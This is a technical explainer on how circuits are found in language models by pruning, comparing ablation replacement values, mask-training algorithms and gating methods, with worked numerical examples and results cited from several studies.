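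In early experiments, Gao and colleagues got good scores much more easily with counterfactual patching, but the circuits were "qualitatively unsatisfying". They also tried letting each removed node take any value it has in the pretraining data, which is one part of the test Chan and colleagues proposed and was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The pretraining mean is therefore a compromise, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the stricter standard.

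### When abnormal activations help

The weakest part of this defence is the claim that moving the model outside its normal range should rarely help a circuit. That is plausible for a node chosen at random, but an optimiser chooses the mask by searching through many thousands of nodes for a combination with a low loss. Even if only a few removals help by accident, the optimiser will tend to find them.

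The effect of such accidents is limited because a constant is the same for both prompts in a pair, so it can't carry information about which answer is right. That information still has to pass through nodes in the circuit, but the constant can change how those nodes respond.

Suppose the neuron whose activation is 5 inside function calls connects to a second neuron with a weight of −0.8. The second neuron also receives +1 after a double quote and −1 after a single quote, and it outputs zero when its total input is negative.

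| | Input after a double quote | Input after a single quote | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 − 4 = −3 | −1 − 4 = −5 | 0 and 0 |
| Inhibiting neuron at its pretraining mean | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 | −1 − 0.08 = −1.08 | 0.92 and 0 |
| Inhibiting neuron at its task mean | 1 − 4 = −3 | −1 − 4 = −5 | 0 and 0 |

In the full model, the second neuron is silent on every task prompt, so it cannot contribute to the choice of quotation mark. Once the mask replaces the inhibiting neuron's activation with its pretraining mean, the second neuron distinguishes the two quotes, and a circuit can use it. The task mean keeps the second neuron silent. Counterfactual patching does too, because the inhibiting neuron's activation is 5 in both prompts. Both replacements supply context that the circuit then doesn't have to compute, so they also prevent it from using behavior that appears only when that context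 is missing.

Ablating the circuit in the full model would reveal a circuit made up entirely of such neurons, since the full model does not use them for the task, but would miss one or two of them among nodes that the model does use.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind of effect in real models. It looked for attention heads that matter when a model works in languages with little training data. One test kept a chosen set of heads and zeroed the rest. On several languages, keeping a comparison set labelled "near-zero" preserved more of a Llama model's accuracy than keeping the proposed circuit. Yet removing the comparison set from the full model did far less damage than removing the circuit. The study suggests that a good score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy or the removal of interfering heads.

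Haider and colleagues argue that zero and mean ablation both shift the distribution of activations, so a pruned circuit may reflect behaviour that compensates for the shift instead of the mechanism the model normally uses. They compare this to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large enough random network already contains a subnetwork that can do a given task without training. They therefore use counterfactual patching, which makes removed nodes push the model towards the wrong answer, so the circuit has to contain whatever distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.

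In their results, a method called DiscoGP that uses zero ablation found a circuit for the names task that was right 93.1% of the time, close to the 95.2% of Edge Pruning, which uses counterfactual patching. But DiscoGP's predictions were much further from the full model's, with a KL divergence of 6.69 against 0.17 for Edge Pruning, and on average it favoured the right name by more than twice as much. The replacement value may explain this, but the methods also differ in other ways, such as DiscoGP's removal of individual weights.

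Jacob Drori's replication is closer to a direct test because he tried both zero ablation and the pretraining mean with the same pruning method. At a given loss, zero ablation gave smaller circuits in all but one of his comparisons, and usually much smaller ones. He used it for the rest of the project, then found several ways his circuits misdescribed the model, which a later section covers. He wrote in hindsight that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but his circuits for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes instead of about 10.

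It isn't clear which of these sizes is closer to the truth. The other 90 nodes may belong to the mechanism, and the circuit found with zero ablation may use a shortcut that bypasses them. Or they may do little except keep activations in their usual range. Removing some nodes outside Drori's circuits also hurt the full model. He suspected that many of these nodes only kept activations in range, because their own activations were dense and hard to interpret.

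Replacing a removed activation with zero is easier to justify in a weight-sparse model than in other models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls zero an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. But in the models of Gao and colleagues, most activations are zero, so later layers receive zeros constantly during training. This makes a zero at any single node normal, but it doesn't make it normal for almost every node to be zero at once.

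### Fitting the replacement

If a fixed value can do damage of its own, one could look for the value that does the least. This is the idea behind optimal ablation. Li and Janson replace a component's activation with the constant

*a*\* = arg min over *a* of E[ *L*( *M*(*X*; *a*), *M*(*X*) ) ],

where *M*(*X*) is the full model's prediction on a task prompt *X*, *M*(*X*; *a*) is its prediction with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures the difference between the two. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the task mean.

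No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. Let *g*(*a*) be the expected loss when the component is fixed at *a*. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is the average of *g* over the values it can take, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. This covers zero, mean and resample ablation. It doesn't cover counterfactual patching, where the replacement depends on the prompt and may carry useful information about it. The task mean is the best constant when the model's output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared error. Real models are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

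Li and Janson argue that any damage beyond what the optimal constant does must be spoofing, because that constant carries no information about the prompt either. They ablated the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small one at a time on the names task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. By this measure, spoofing caused most of the loss under those three methods. The figure was 89% for counterfactual patching, which also avoids most conflicts because the two prompts share nearly all their words.

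Fitting the constants also improves circuits. Li and Janson searched for circuits on the names task by learning a mask over edges and the constants together. With 1,000 edges, the circuit's KL divergence from the full model was 32% lower than with counterfactual patching, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. The advantage was larger for smaller circuits.

Li and Janson also compared these circuits with ones earlier researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the handmade one had a loss only 29% lower on the names task and 42% lower on the task about the years of a war. Under the other kinds of ablation, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the handmade ones and losses 70% to 85% lower. Li and Janson take the smaller gap under optimal ablation as evidence for their method, because they assume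 that careful manual work had already found the important parts.

That assumption is reasonable, but a lower loss is ambiguous evidence because the fitted constants are extra parameters, which could help a circuit do the task in a way that the model does not. Li and Janson consider this risk small for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms that could do the same job. Their argument does not cover the inhibited neuron in the example above, which is inactive on the task's prompts but may be active on others, so keeping it need not waste capacity. Optimal ablation could set the inhibiting neuron to whatever value makes the inhibited one most useful.

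*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested one circuit of 500 edges on a task in which the model completes the documentation of a Python function. It measured how often the circuit agreed with the model separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, since a circuit that describes the model should also reproduce its mistakes.

| Ablation | Faithfulness score | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
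|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Resample | 0.842 | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Optimal | 1.043 | 89.9% | 60.0% |

Optimal ablation gave by far the best faithfulness score, but reproduced the fewest of the model's mistakes. Compared with mean ablation, it made the circuit much better at the task but slightly worse at reproducing those mistakes. The result comes from a single circuit found by a different search method, so it may not hold for circuits fitted together with their constants.

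### How far the scores move

The score for that one circuit ran from 0.651 to 1.043, although its edges stayed the same. Part of the reason lies in how researchers normalise such scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which evaluates circuits of neurons with mean ablation, uses a common definition:

faithfulness = E[ *m*(*C*) − *m*(∅) ] / E[ *m*(*M*) − *m*(∅) ].

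Here *m* is a measure of performance on the task (not a mask entry), *C* is the circuit with everything else ablated, *M* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it performs no better than the fully ablated model. Changing the replacement value affects both the circuit's result, *m*(*C*), and the baseline, *m*(∅).

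Miller and colleagues examined how much the choices in ablation experiments matter. They list six: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy a signal or restore it, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. Seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination.

Miller and colleagues' main case is a well-known handmade circuit for the names task in GPT-2 Small. Its discoverers described it as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. They reported that it preserved 87% of the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the average rose to nearly 150%, meaning the gap was larger in the circuit than in the full model. Results also varied enormously between prompts, with some above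 10,000%.

The score also depended on how many prompts were averaged. The discoverers had averaged over prompts with random names, and Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87% by averaging over only about four such prompts. With more prompts, the score rose. They suggest that an average over a few prompts still favours particular wrong names, whereas an average over many removes the information about names. Averaging over a single prompt would be resample ablation, so averaging over a few falls between resample and mean ablation. Gao and colleagues average over pretraining data, which is plentiful, so their method can easily avoid this problem.

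A third case is a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports a player is known for. The circuit worked when the researchers who found it used mean ablation, but its accuracy fell to zero when Miller and colleagues replaced the removed activations with ones from other prompts. With mean ablation, a model that lacks the relevant information can only guess among the three sports, and is right a third of the time. An activation from a prompt about another athlete instead pushes the model towards that athlete's sport. Miller and colleagues point out that the original researchers only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, and that their conclusion still stands.

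These differences matter more because the ranking of circuits changes too. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several search methods many times, paired circuits of the same size from the same method, and checked whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also did better on new prompts. For circuits that ACDC found in InterpBench, a collection of small models with known circuits, the higher-scoring circuit did worse 8.4% of the time with resample ablation and 51.9% of the time (about what chance would give) with zero ablation.

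### Which replacement to use

For pruning in the style of Gao and colleagues, the pretraining mean is a sensible default. It needs no paired prompts, takes one pass over a sample of data, and makes the circuit account for the context of the task as well as the final choice. Its main weakness is that it can activate nodes that are inactive when the full model does the task. Zero ablation is even simpler but has the same weakness. It also produces smaller circuits, but that is not a good reason to prefer it, since the smaller circuits Drori found with it turned out to be misleading.

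The task mean suits a narrower question, where the researcher takes the context as given. It keeps removed nodes close to their values on the task, which is safer, but the resulting circuit cannot explain how the model recognised the situation. Counterfactual patching is narrower still. It is good at finding the nodes that carry one particular detail if the two prompts line up token by token. Li and Janson note that suitable pairs can be hard or impossible to construct for some behaviours. Gao and colleagues already have pairs for all 20 of their tasks, so they object to the method because it leaves machinery out of the circuit, not because constructing pairs is extra work.

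Resample ablation over the pretraining data is the most demanding test, so it provides the most convincing evidence for a circuit that survives it. It preserves the natural variation of each node, but values drawn separately for different nodes can be inconsistent with one another. A circuit may therefore fail because it is wrong, or only because the inconsistent values disrupt it. Optimal ablation is best suited to measuring how much information a component contributes, which is what Li and Janson designed it for. Using it to prune single nodes would add a fitted constant for each of the 180,224 nodes in a model like the one described earlier, and the optimiser could adjust these constants to make a wrong circuit work.

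A researcher can prune with one replacement and test with another. Once the mask is fixed, trying another value of μ takes only a few more runs of the model. If a circuit found with the pretraining mean also works with the task mean, it probably doesn't depend on neurons that the missing context would have kept inactive.

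## Training the mask

Once the prompts, nodes and replacement values are set, the remaining step is to choose which nodes to keep. The 180,224 nodes counted earlier allow 2 to the power of 180,224 different masks, too many to search exhaustively. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) divides existing methods into greedy searches such as ACDC, rankings by estimated importance, and masks trained by gradient descent. Gao and colleagues train the mask. Their algorithm is short, but it uses only an approximate gradient, and turning the trained mask into a circuit takes several more steps.

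### The training loop

Each node *i* has a mask parameter θᵢ, a number between −1 and 1, and training proceeds as follows.

1. Draw every θᵢ from a normal distribution centred slightly above zero, and clamp it to the range from −1 to 1.
2. Pass each parameter through the Heaviside step function, which gives a mask entry *m*ᵢ of 1 if θᵢ is positive and 0 if it is negative.
3. Run the masked model on 64 pairs of prompts and compute the loss *L* = *L*task + λ Σ *m*ᵢ, where *L*task is the task loss and the sum is the number of nodes kept.
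4. Compute gradients backwards through the model, using the derivative of a sigmoid in place of the derivative of the step function.
5. Update the parameters with AdamW, clamp them again, and return to step 2 with a slightly lower learning rate.

The published settings are only the point from which automatic tuning begins.

| Setting | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Penalty per node, λ | 0.0001 nats |
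| Learning rate | 0.003 |
| Mean of the initial parameters | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the initial parameters | 0.01 |
| Temperature of the sigmoid | 1 |
| Weight decay | 0.001 |
| 1 − β₂ (how quickly AdamW forgets old gradients) | 0.05 |
| Share of training spent raising the learning rate | 5% |

The last row contradicts the paper's text, where the learning rate falls from the start without warmup. Anyone reimplementing the method may have to try both schedules.

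With these values, the average parameter is ten standard deviations above zero, so every node starts switched on. Training then removes nodes from the full model.

A node is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the task loss by more than the penalty λ, which is 0.0001 nats. Li and Janson point out that the threshold in ACDC sets the same trade-off. The total penalty is 0.01 nats for a circuit of 100 nodes and 18 nats for the full set of 180,224, while guessing between two answers gives a task loss of 0.69 nats.

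Training on task loss favours masks that lead to right answers, whether or not the full model gives those answers. If a node always makes the model a little less confident in the right quotation mark, removing it lowers both the task loss and the penalty, so training will drop it even though the model uses it on every prompt. Li and Janson instead minimise the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. They argue that a model may give up some performance on one kind of prompt to do better on others, and that a search for the best performance can miss the mechanisms responsible. Under KL divergence, no circuit can score better than the full model. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, also minimised KL divergence when they pruned small transformers down to short programs, and Haider and colleagues combine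 it with a term that favours right answers. Matching the full model's predictions seems the better objective for a circuit meant to explain that model.

### What the gradient measures

With subscripts for node *i* and token *t*, the value that later layers receive is, as before,

*x*ᵢₜ = *m*ᵢ *a*ᵢₜ + (1 − *m*ᵢ) μᵢ.

Raising *m*ᵢ by a small amount changes *x*ᵢₜ by *a*ᵢₜ − μᵢ times that amount. Since the same mask entry applies at every token, the chain rule gives

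*g*ᵢ = ∂*L*task/∂*m*ᵢ = Σₜ (∂*L*task/∂*x*ᵢₜ) · (*a*ᵢₜ − μᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the batch. The first factor is how much the loss changes when the node's value changes slightly, and the second is how far the node's real activation is from its mean. Their product, with the sign reversed, estimates how much the loss would rise if the node were ablated. Interpretability researchers call this kind of estimate an attribution score. The training loop recomputes it at every step, in the model as currently pruned.

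The paired prompts make the score better at identifying the right nodes. Suppose that raising the activation of either of two nodes by 1 favours the double quote and changes the loss by 0.3 nats. The first node's activation is 1 above its mean after a double quote and 1 below it after a single quote. The second node's activation is 1 above its mean in both cases.

| | Prompt with a double quote | Prompt with a single quote | Average |
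|---|---|---|---|
| Node that carries the type of quote | (−0.3) × (+1) = −0.3 | (+0.3) × (−1) = −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Node with the same activation in both | (−0.3) × (+1) = −0.3 | (+0.3) × (+1) = +0.3 | 0 |

The constant node helps on one prompt exactly as much as it hurts on the other, so only the penalty acts on it, and training removes it.

The full gradient on a mask parameter includes the penalty and the slope of the sigmoid:

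∂*L*/∂θᵢ ≈ (*g*ᵢ + λ) · *s*(θᵢ), with *s*(θ) = σ(θ/*T*) · (1 − σ(θ/*T*)) / *T*.

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and *T* is the temperature. The slope *s* is always positive, so the sign of *g*ᵢ + λ determines whether the parameter rises or falls. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the parameter rises when *g*ᵢ + λ is negative. The table shows this calculation for two nodes whose parameters are both 0.1.

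| | Node A | Node B |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution gradient, *g* | −0.0003 | −0.00005 |
| With the penalty, *g* + λ | −0.0002 | +0.00005 |
| Times the slope, 0.249 | −0.00005 | +0.000012 |
| Change in θ under plain gradient descent | +0.00000015 | −0.00000004 |
| Change in θ under AdamW, if the gradient is steady | about +0.003 | about −0.003 |

Both nodes reduce the task loss, but node B reduces it by less than the penalty for keeping the node. Under plain gradient descent, node B's mask parameter would need about 2.7 million steps to fall from 0.1 to zero. AdamW divides each gradient by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so a steady gradient moves the parameter by about the learning rate per step, however small the gradient is. With AdamW, node B switches off after about 33 steps at the full learning rate.

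As a side effect, the mask parameter of a node with a gradient of −0.3 rises no faster than that of a node with a gradient of −0.0003. The parameter therefore mostly reflects how consistently the node's benefit outweighed the sparsity penalty, and is a poor measure of how much the node matters.

It also means that the unneeded nodes cross zero almost together, because they start at nearly the same value and fall at nearly the same speed. With steady gradients, most would switch off between steps 27 and 40. Removing any one of them seemed harmless while the others were still on, but the loss may jump when thousands switch off at once. Nodes that turn out to matter then get strongly negative gradients and can return, because the formula for *g*ᵢ also works when *m*ᵢ is 0. A larger initial spread would stagger the removals, which may be one reason the method needs so much tuning.

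### The slope of the surrogate

At a temperature of 1, the sigmoid makes almost no difference, because clamping keeps θ between −1 and 1, where the sigmoid's slope hardly changes.

| θ | Slope at *T* = 1 | Slope at *T* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 2.50 |
| ±0.1 | 0.249 | 1.97 |
| ±0.5 | 0.235 | 0.066 |
| ±1 | 0.197 | 0.00045 |

A slope that stays between 0.20 and 0.25 amounts to a straight-through estimator multiplied by a nearly constant factor, and AdamW cancels constant factors.

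*Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for networks whose weights are rounded to a few allowed values. Training these networks also requires a substitute for the derivative of a step. With Adam, a model trained with a custom surrogate and one trained with the straight-through estimator keep nearly the same weights throughout training if they start with the same weights and use the same learning rate. The theorem requires a small learning rate and a surrogate slope that varies smoothly and stays above some positive minimum. The paper also tests the idea on ResNet50, an image classifier. Rounding a mask parameter to 0 or 1 is much like rounding a weight to two values, so the result should largely carry over, although mask training also involves clamping.

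At a temperature of 0.1, the slope at the edge of the range is about 5,500 times smaller than at zero. Plain gradient descent would hardly ever reverse a decision once a parameter had moved well away from zero. AdamW compensates for most of this by dividing by the size of recent gradients. However, Node B's gradient at θ = 1 would be about 0.00000002, close to the tiny constant that Adam usually adds to avoid dividing by zero, so its steps would still shrink. A low temperature therefore makes early decisions, including wrong ones, somewhat harder to reverse.

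The theorem shows that training behaves similarly with the two surrogates, but not that either leads to a good mask. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (2025) describes the straight-through estimator as a heuristic that works well in practice.

### Where the gradient is wrong

Gao and colleagues call their gradient biased, meaning that its errors do not average out over many batches. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) likewise calls the straight-through estimator biased, because it ignores the step function. A mask entry can only be 0 or 1, so what matters is the difference in loss between those two settings. The gradient gives the slope at the current setting, so using it to estimate that difference assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two.

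The loss is usually far from linear. Suppose one node alone decides between two answers. With the node on, the right answer leads by some number of logits (the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities), and with it off, the two answers tie. The loss is ln(1 + e^−lead).

| Lead with the node on | True rise in loss if removed | Estimate while the node is on | Estimate while the node is off |
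|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 0.00007 | 6 |

When the lead is 12, the model gives the correct answer a probability so near 1 that a small change in the node barely changes the loss. The estimate of 0.00007 is below the penalty of 0.0001, so the parameter falls, even though this node does the entire task. As soon as the parameter drops below zero, the estimate jumps to 6 and AdamW pushes the parameter back up. Training can undo this kind of mistake because it recomputes the gradient after each change.

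Other mistakes are harder to undo. Suppose a neuron affects the answer only through one write to a residual channel, and the mask has switched off both the neuron and the write. Changing the neuron has no effect because its write is blocked. Unblocking the write has almost no effect either, because the neuron feeding it is stuck at its mean. Both attribution gradients are close to zero, so the penalty keeps both nodes off, even though switching them on together might lower the loss considerably. Training therefore has to keep such chains from the start.

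Redundant nodes cause a different problem. If either of two nodes is enough for the task, each looks unimportant while the other is on. Both nodes' mask parameters fall until one node switches off, and then the other becomes essential. Which one stays on may depend only on the initial noise. A later section covers how much circuits vary between random seeds.

### From trained parameters to a finished circuit

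The task loss at the end of training is rarely the target of 0.15 nats, so Gao and colleagues choose the number of kept nodes, *k*, afterwards by bisection. They test a value of *k*, then try a larger one if the loss is too high or a smaller one if it is too low. If *k* can be anything up to 180,224, this takes about 18 tests. Presumably they rank the nodes by mask parameter and keep the top *k*. They found that the resulting *k* sometimes differs substantially from the number of nodes kept at the end of training.

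That difference matters because the parameters rank nodes poorly. Under AdamW, a parameter with a steady negative gradient can climb from 0.1 to the limit of 1 in about 300 steps at the full learning rate. Important nodes and nodes whose benefit barely exceeds the penalty for keeping them may therefore end up tied at 1. If bisection has to remove some of these nodes, their parameters give no basis for choosing which. Bisection also assumes that adding nodes always lowers the loss, which Li and Janson note is not guaranteed. If the loss goes up and down as *k* grows, the search finds one point where it crosses 0.15, and a smaller circuit may also meet that threshold.

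The pruned models are often badly calibrated, with probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough. To correct this, Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, using 16 steps of LBFGS, an optimiser that suits problems with few parameters. A shift common to all tokens would not change any probability, so the shift must differ between tokens or apply to the difference between the two answers.

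Recalibration can make a weak circuit look strong. Suppose that a circuit gives the right quotation mark a lead of only 0.5 logits on every prompt. Its loss is 0.47 nats. Multiplying the logits by 4 raises the lead to 2 and lowers the loss to 0.13, which meets the target. The shift can do even more:

| | Lead of the double quote when it is right | Lead of the double quote when it is wrong | Average loss |
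|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit alone | 3 | 1 | 0.68 |
| After subtracting 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 |
| After also doubling | 2 | −2 | 0.13 |

The circuit alone always predicts a double quote, so it is right half of the time. It still carries information about the quote type to the output, which no scale or shift could supply. But the recalibration converts that information into a decision, so the circuit can be missing the parts of the full model that do this.

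Something similar happened in the bracket-counting circuit, where Gao and colleagues found that ablating the last MLP block hurt performance on the task, but they could leave the block out if they rescaled a single channel that feeds it. They describe this rescaling as equivalent to the recalibration, and say it is unclear whether recalibrating is principled in general. A cautious researcher would report the loss both before and after recalibrating.

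The settings also need tuning. For every combination of model and task, the team runs CARBS, a program that proposes new settings based on earlier results. It makes eight proposals in each of 32 rounds, which means 256 pruning runs for one circuit and 5,120 for all 20 tasks. The first rounds generally give poor results and the last ones are far better, so a single run with the published starting values is likely to give a much larger circuit than the paper reports.

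Choosing the best of 256 runs can also favour lucky ones. Some masks will be small because they describe the model efficiently, and others because they rely on a shortcut that happens to work on these prompts. Size and loss don't distinguish the two, and Drori's replication warns that pursuing only these measures may produce a misleading explanation. Tuning also complicates comparisons between models, since the same 256 runs may get closer to the smallest possible circuit in one model than in another.

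Even after pruning, Gao and colleagues find a few nodes in their circuits that have almost no effect on the loss, and they remove these by hand when they study a circuit closely. Pruning may leave such nodes because they cancel each other. If one node adds a signal to a channel and another subtracts it, removing only one of them raises the loss, even though removing both would not. The gradient misses this because it measures the effect of each node separately. A person removing nodes by hand can find such pairs, but may also remove a node that has no visible effect on average and yet matters on a few unusual prompts.

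In a few cases, the researchers also removed a node that contributed to the circuit and rescaled another to compensate. In the bracket-counting circuit, attention blocks in layers 2 and 3 make correlated writes to the same channel, so the researchers removed the layer 3 write and scaled up the layer 2 write. They warn that this operation can hide superposition if applied freely, so they tested it in the full model. Setting the layer 3 write to zero raised the pretraining loss by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a linear function of the layer 2 write raised the loss by only 0.0007. Most of the layer 3 write's contribution was therefore redundant with the layer 2 write.

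### Ranking the nodes once

The attribution scores can also select a circuit without any training. This method computes *g*ᵢ for every node in the full model and keeps the *k* nodes whose removal should raise the loss most. It takes one forward and one backward pass per batch and has almost nothing to tune. When Gao and colleagues used this method as a baseline, learned masks found much smaller circuits at every target loss.

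At the first step of mask training, all nodes are on, so the gradients are the attribution scores of the full model, and comparing them with λ is equivalent to ranking the nodes and applying a cutoff. Training improves on a one-off ranking in the later steps, when the scores reflect which nodes have already been removed. A one-off ranking may discard both of two redundant nodes, and it can give a very low score to a node that the model depends on completely, as in the case above where the lead was 12. Li and Janson object to gradient-based importance because a gradient describes only small changes, and large models are highly nonlinear.

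A gradient method did have the best average score on the *MIB* benchmark, as noted earlier, but it averages gradients over several inputs between the two prompts of a pair, which partly corrects for the curve in the loss. The benchmark also uses edges between whole heads and blocks in dense models, where there are far fewer components to rank.

### Gates that can be partly open

Gao and colleagues keep their masks strictly on or off during training, so they can only approximate the gradient. Most other methods let a gate pass part of an activation during training, so that ordinary gradients exist, and round the gate to 0 or 1 at the end.

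Li and Janson say that training each *m*ᵢ as an ordinary number between 0 and 1 is likely to get stuck, with gates settling at whatever fraction gives the lowest loss instead of opening or closing completely.

Hard concrete gates address this with random sampling. Christos Louizos, Max Welling and Diederik Kingma introduced them in 2018 for making networks sparse, Cao and colleagues used them on BERT, and Bhaskar and colleagues use them in Edge Pruning. In the version that Haider and colleagues use, each gate has a trainable number α, and every training step draws a random *u* between 0 and 1 and computes

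*v* = σ( [ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)) + ln α] / 0.66 )

*m* = min(1, max(0, 1.2*v* − 0.1)).

The second line stretches *v* to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips it to the range from 0 to 1. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) explains that clipping gives the exact values 0 and 1 nonzero probability. When ln α is 0, the gate is fully closed in 17% of draws, fully open in another 17%, and partly open in the rest. The penalty for each gate is the probability that it is not fully closed, σ(ln α + 1.58), which is a smooth function of α and needs no surrogate.

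Another option, called REINFORCE, is to sample each gate as either 0 or 1 and learn only from the resulting losses. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) found hard concrete gates much more effective. Li and Janson also got poor estimates from a sampling method of this type, because most of the variation in the loss comes from the other gates sampled at the same time.

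The weak point of hard concrete gates is the rounding. Haider and colleagues keep a gate if ln α is above −1.58, which means it was at least partly open more than half the time. At ln α = −1, the gate's median value during training is 0.12, yet the final circuit passes the whole activation. The final circuit can therefore behave quite differently from the models sampled during training. In Li and Janson's experiments, many gates had not settled as open or closed after 10,000 batches, although including or excluding most of them generally made little difference to performance.

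Gao and colleagues tried hard concrete gates for pruning, but the gates did not outperform their own method. They give no figures for the comparison, so it is hard to know how close the two were.

Continuous sparsification avoids the randomness. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) sets each gate to *m* = σ(βθ) and raises β after every pass through the data. When θ is 0.2, the gate is 0.55 at β = 1, 0.88 at β = 10, and practically 1 at β = 100. Gates that start half open become nearly binary before the final rounding, which replaces the sigmoid with the step function. The gradient is exact for the model being trained, but as β grows it vanishes for all gates except those with θ near zero, much as the surrogate's does at a low temperature. β therefore has to rise slowly enough for training to find a good mask before the gates stop changing.

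Mondorf and colleagues tested their method on four small transformers with weights set by a compiler, so that the correct neurons were known. The method recovered all of them. This is a useful check that the optimiser works, but compiled models are tidier than trained ones, so a method that passes this test can still handle superposition poorly.

Uniform gradient sampling, which Li and Janson developed, is the best-justified of these methods. It gives each gate a probability *p* of being on, so the gradient with respect to *p* is the average difference in loss between having the gate on and having it off. That difference is the quantity the straight-through estimator gets wrong. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, it equals the average slope over all the positions in between:

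*L*(1) − *L*(0) = ∫₀¹ *L*′(α) dα,

where α is the fraction of the activation that the gate passes. A slope measured at a random α between 0 and 1 is therefore right on average, as long as only one gate is partly open. In the example with a lead of 4, the slope is −2 at one end and −0.07 at the other, but its average over the whole range is −0.67, the true difference.

The method leaves a random selection of gates partly open at once, because measuring one gate at a time would take far too long. It assumes that these gates don't disturb each other much. A gate is partly open with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and otherwise fully on or off. Unsettled gates with *p* = 0.5 are partly open in 25% of samples, while nearly settled ones with *p* = 0.99 are partly open in 1%. A gate receives a task gradient only from samples in which it is partly open. As gates become settled, fewer of them are partly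 open, and the sampled models come to resemble the final circuit. In Li and Janson's runs, all but a few gates ended up clearly on or off.

On the names task in GPT-2 Small with counterfactual patching, uniform gradient sampling found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.22. The smallest comparable circuit from ACDC had about twice as many edges. Li and Janson report that uniform gradient sampling beat ACDC, attribution ranking and hard concrete gates at every circuit size, on both of their tasks and with all four replacement values they tried. They also tested the Edge Pruning code, which did no better than their own version of hard concrete gates. Huang and colleagues later based their pruning on Li and Janson's work.

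These results are for edges between heads and blocks in GPT-2 Small. A node mask for a weight-sparse model has several times as many entries, and with more gates partly open, it is less safe to assume that they don't interfere. Gao and colleagues don't report a comparison with uniform gradient sampling, which would be worth trying because it directly targets the bias in their gradient.

### Better starting points and fixed sizes

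Training can also begin from an attribution ranking. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, did this for Edge Pruning in a competition based on the *MIB* benchmark. They ranked the edges within each layer by the absolute value of their attribution scores, then converted the ranks into probabilities of being kept so that, on average, 90% or 95% of the edges started out removed. They set each hard concrete gate's α to match its probability and trained for 1,000 steps.

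The competition used two measures. The first is the circuit's performance relative to the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes. The second is the difference between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, where lower is better.

| Private test set | Performance: attribution only | Performance: with training | Difference: attribution only | Difference: with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names task, GPT-2 Small | 1.89 | 2.37 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
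| Names task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.73 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.15 | 1.16 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Average | 1.59 | 1.75 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Nearly all the performance gain comes from one model and task, and the circuits matched the model's behaviour slightly less closely in all three cases. A performance above 1 means that the circuits outperformed the model they were supposed to describe. Averaging the trained scores with those of three attribution methods gave the best overall result, with a performance of 1.83 and a difference of 0.03. The table has no Edge Pruning run from an ordinary start, so it doesn't show how much the warm start contributed.

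A warm start would probably save time in Gao and colleagues' method more than it would change the result, because the method's first gradients are already attribution scores. It could still help by spreading out the starting parameters so that the least useful nodes cross zero first, instead of thousands of nodes crossing together. Starting with most nodes off would be riskier, since a chain of nodes that is off from the beginning may never get a useful gradient.

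Another variation, used in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), replaces the penalty with a fixed number of attention heads to keep, *k*, chosen before training. At every step the *k* heads with the highest scores are on, and the scores are trained using a straight-through estimator with a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.1. There is no λ to tune and no cutoff to find afterwards, because the optimiser always works with a circuit of the final size. However, finding the smallest circuit that reaches 0.15 nats requires training a new mask for each size tried, whereas Gao and colleagues only have to re-evaluate a mask they have already trained.

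## Reading the circuits found in a Python code model

Pruning produces a list of nodes and the weights that connect them, but a person still has to work out what the circuit computes. Gao and colleagues did this for three of their 20 tasks, spending about a researcher-day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these examples are probably easier to understand than the average circuit.

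To read a circuit, the researchers looked at which tokens give a node high or low activations, then followed the signs of its weights to see how it affects later nodes. They checked their descriptions by patching, which means replacing a node's activation and seeing whether the output changes as the description implies.

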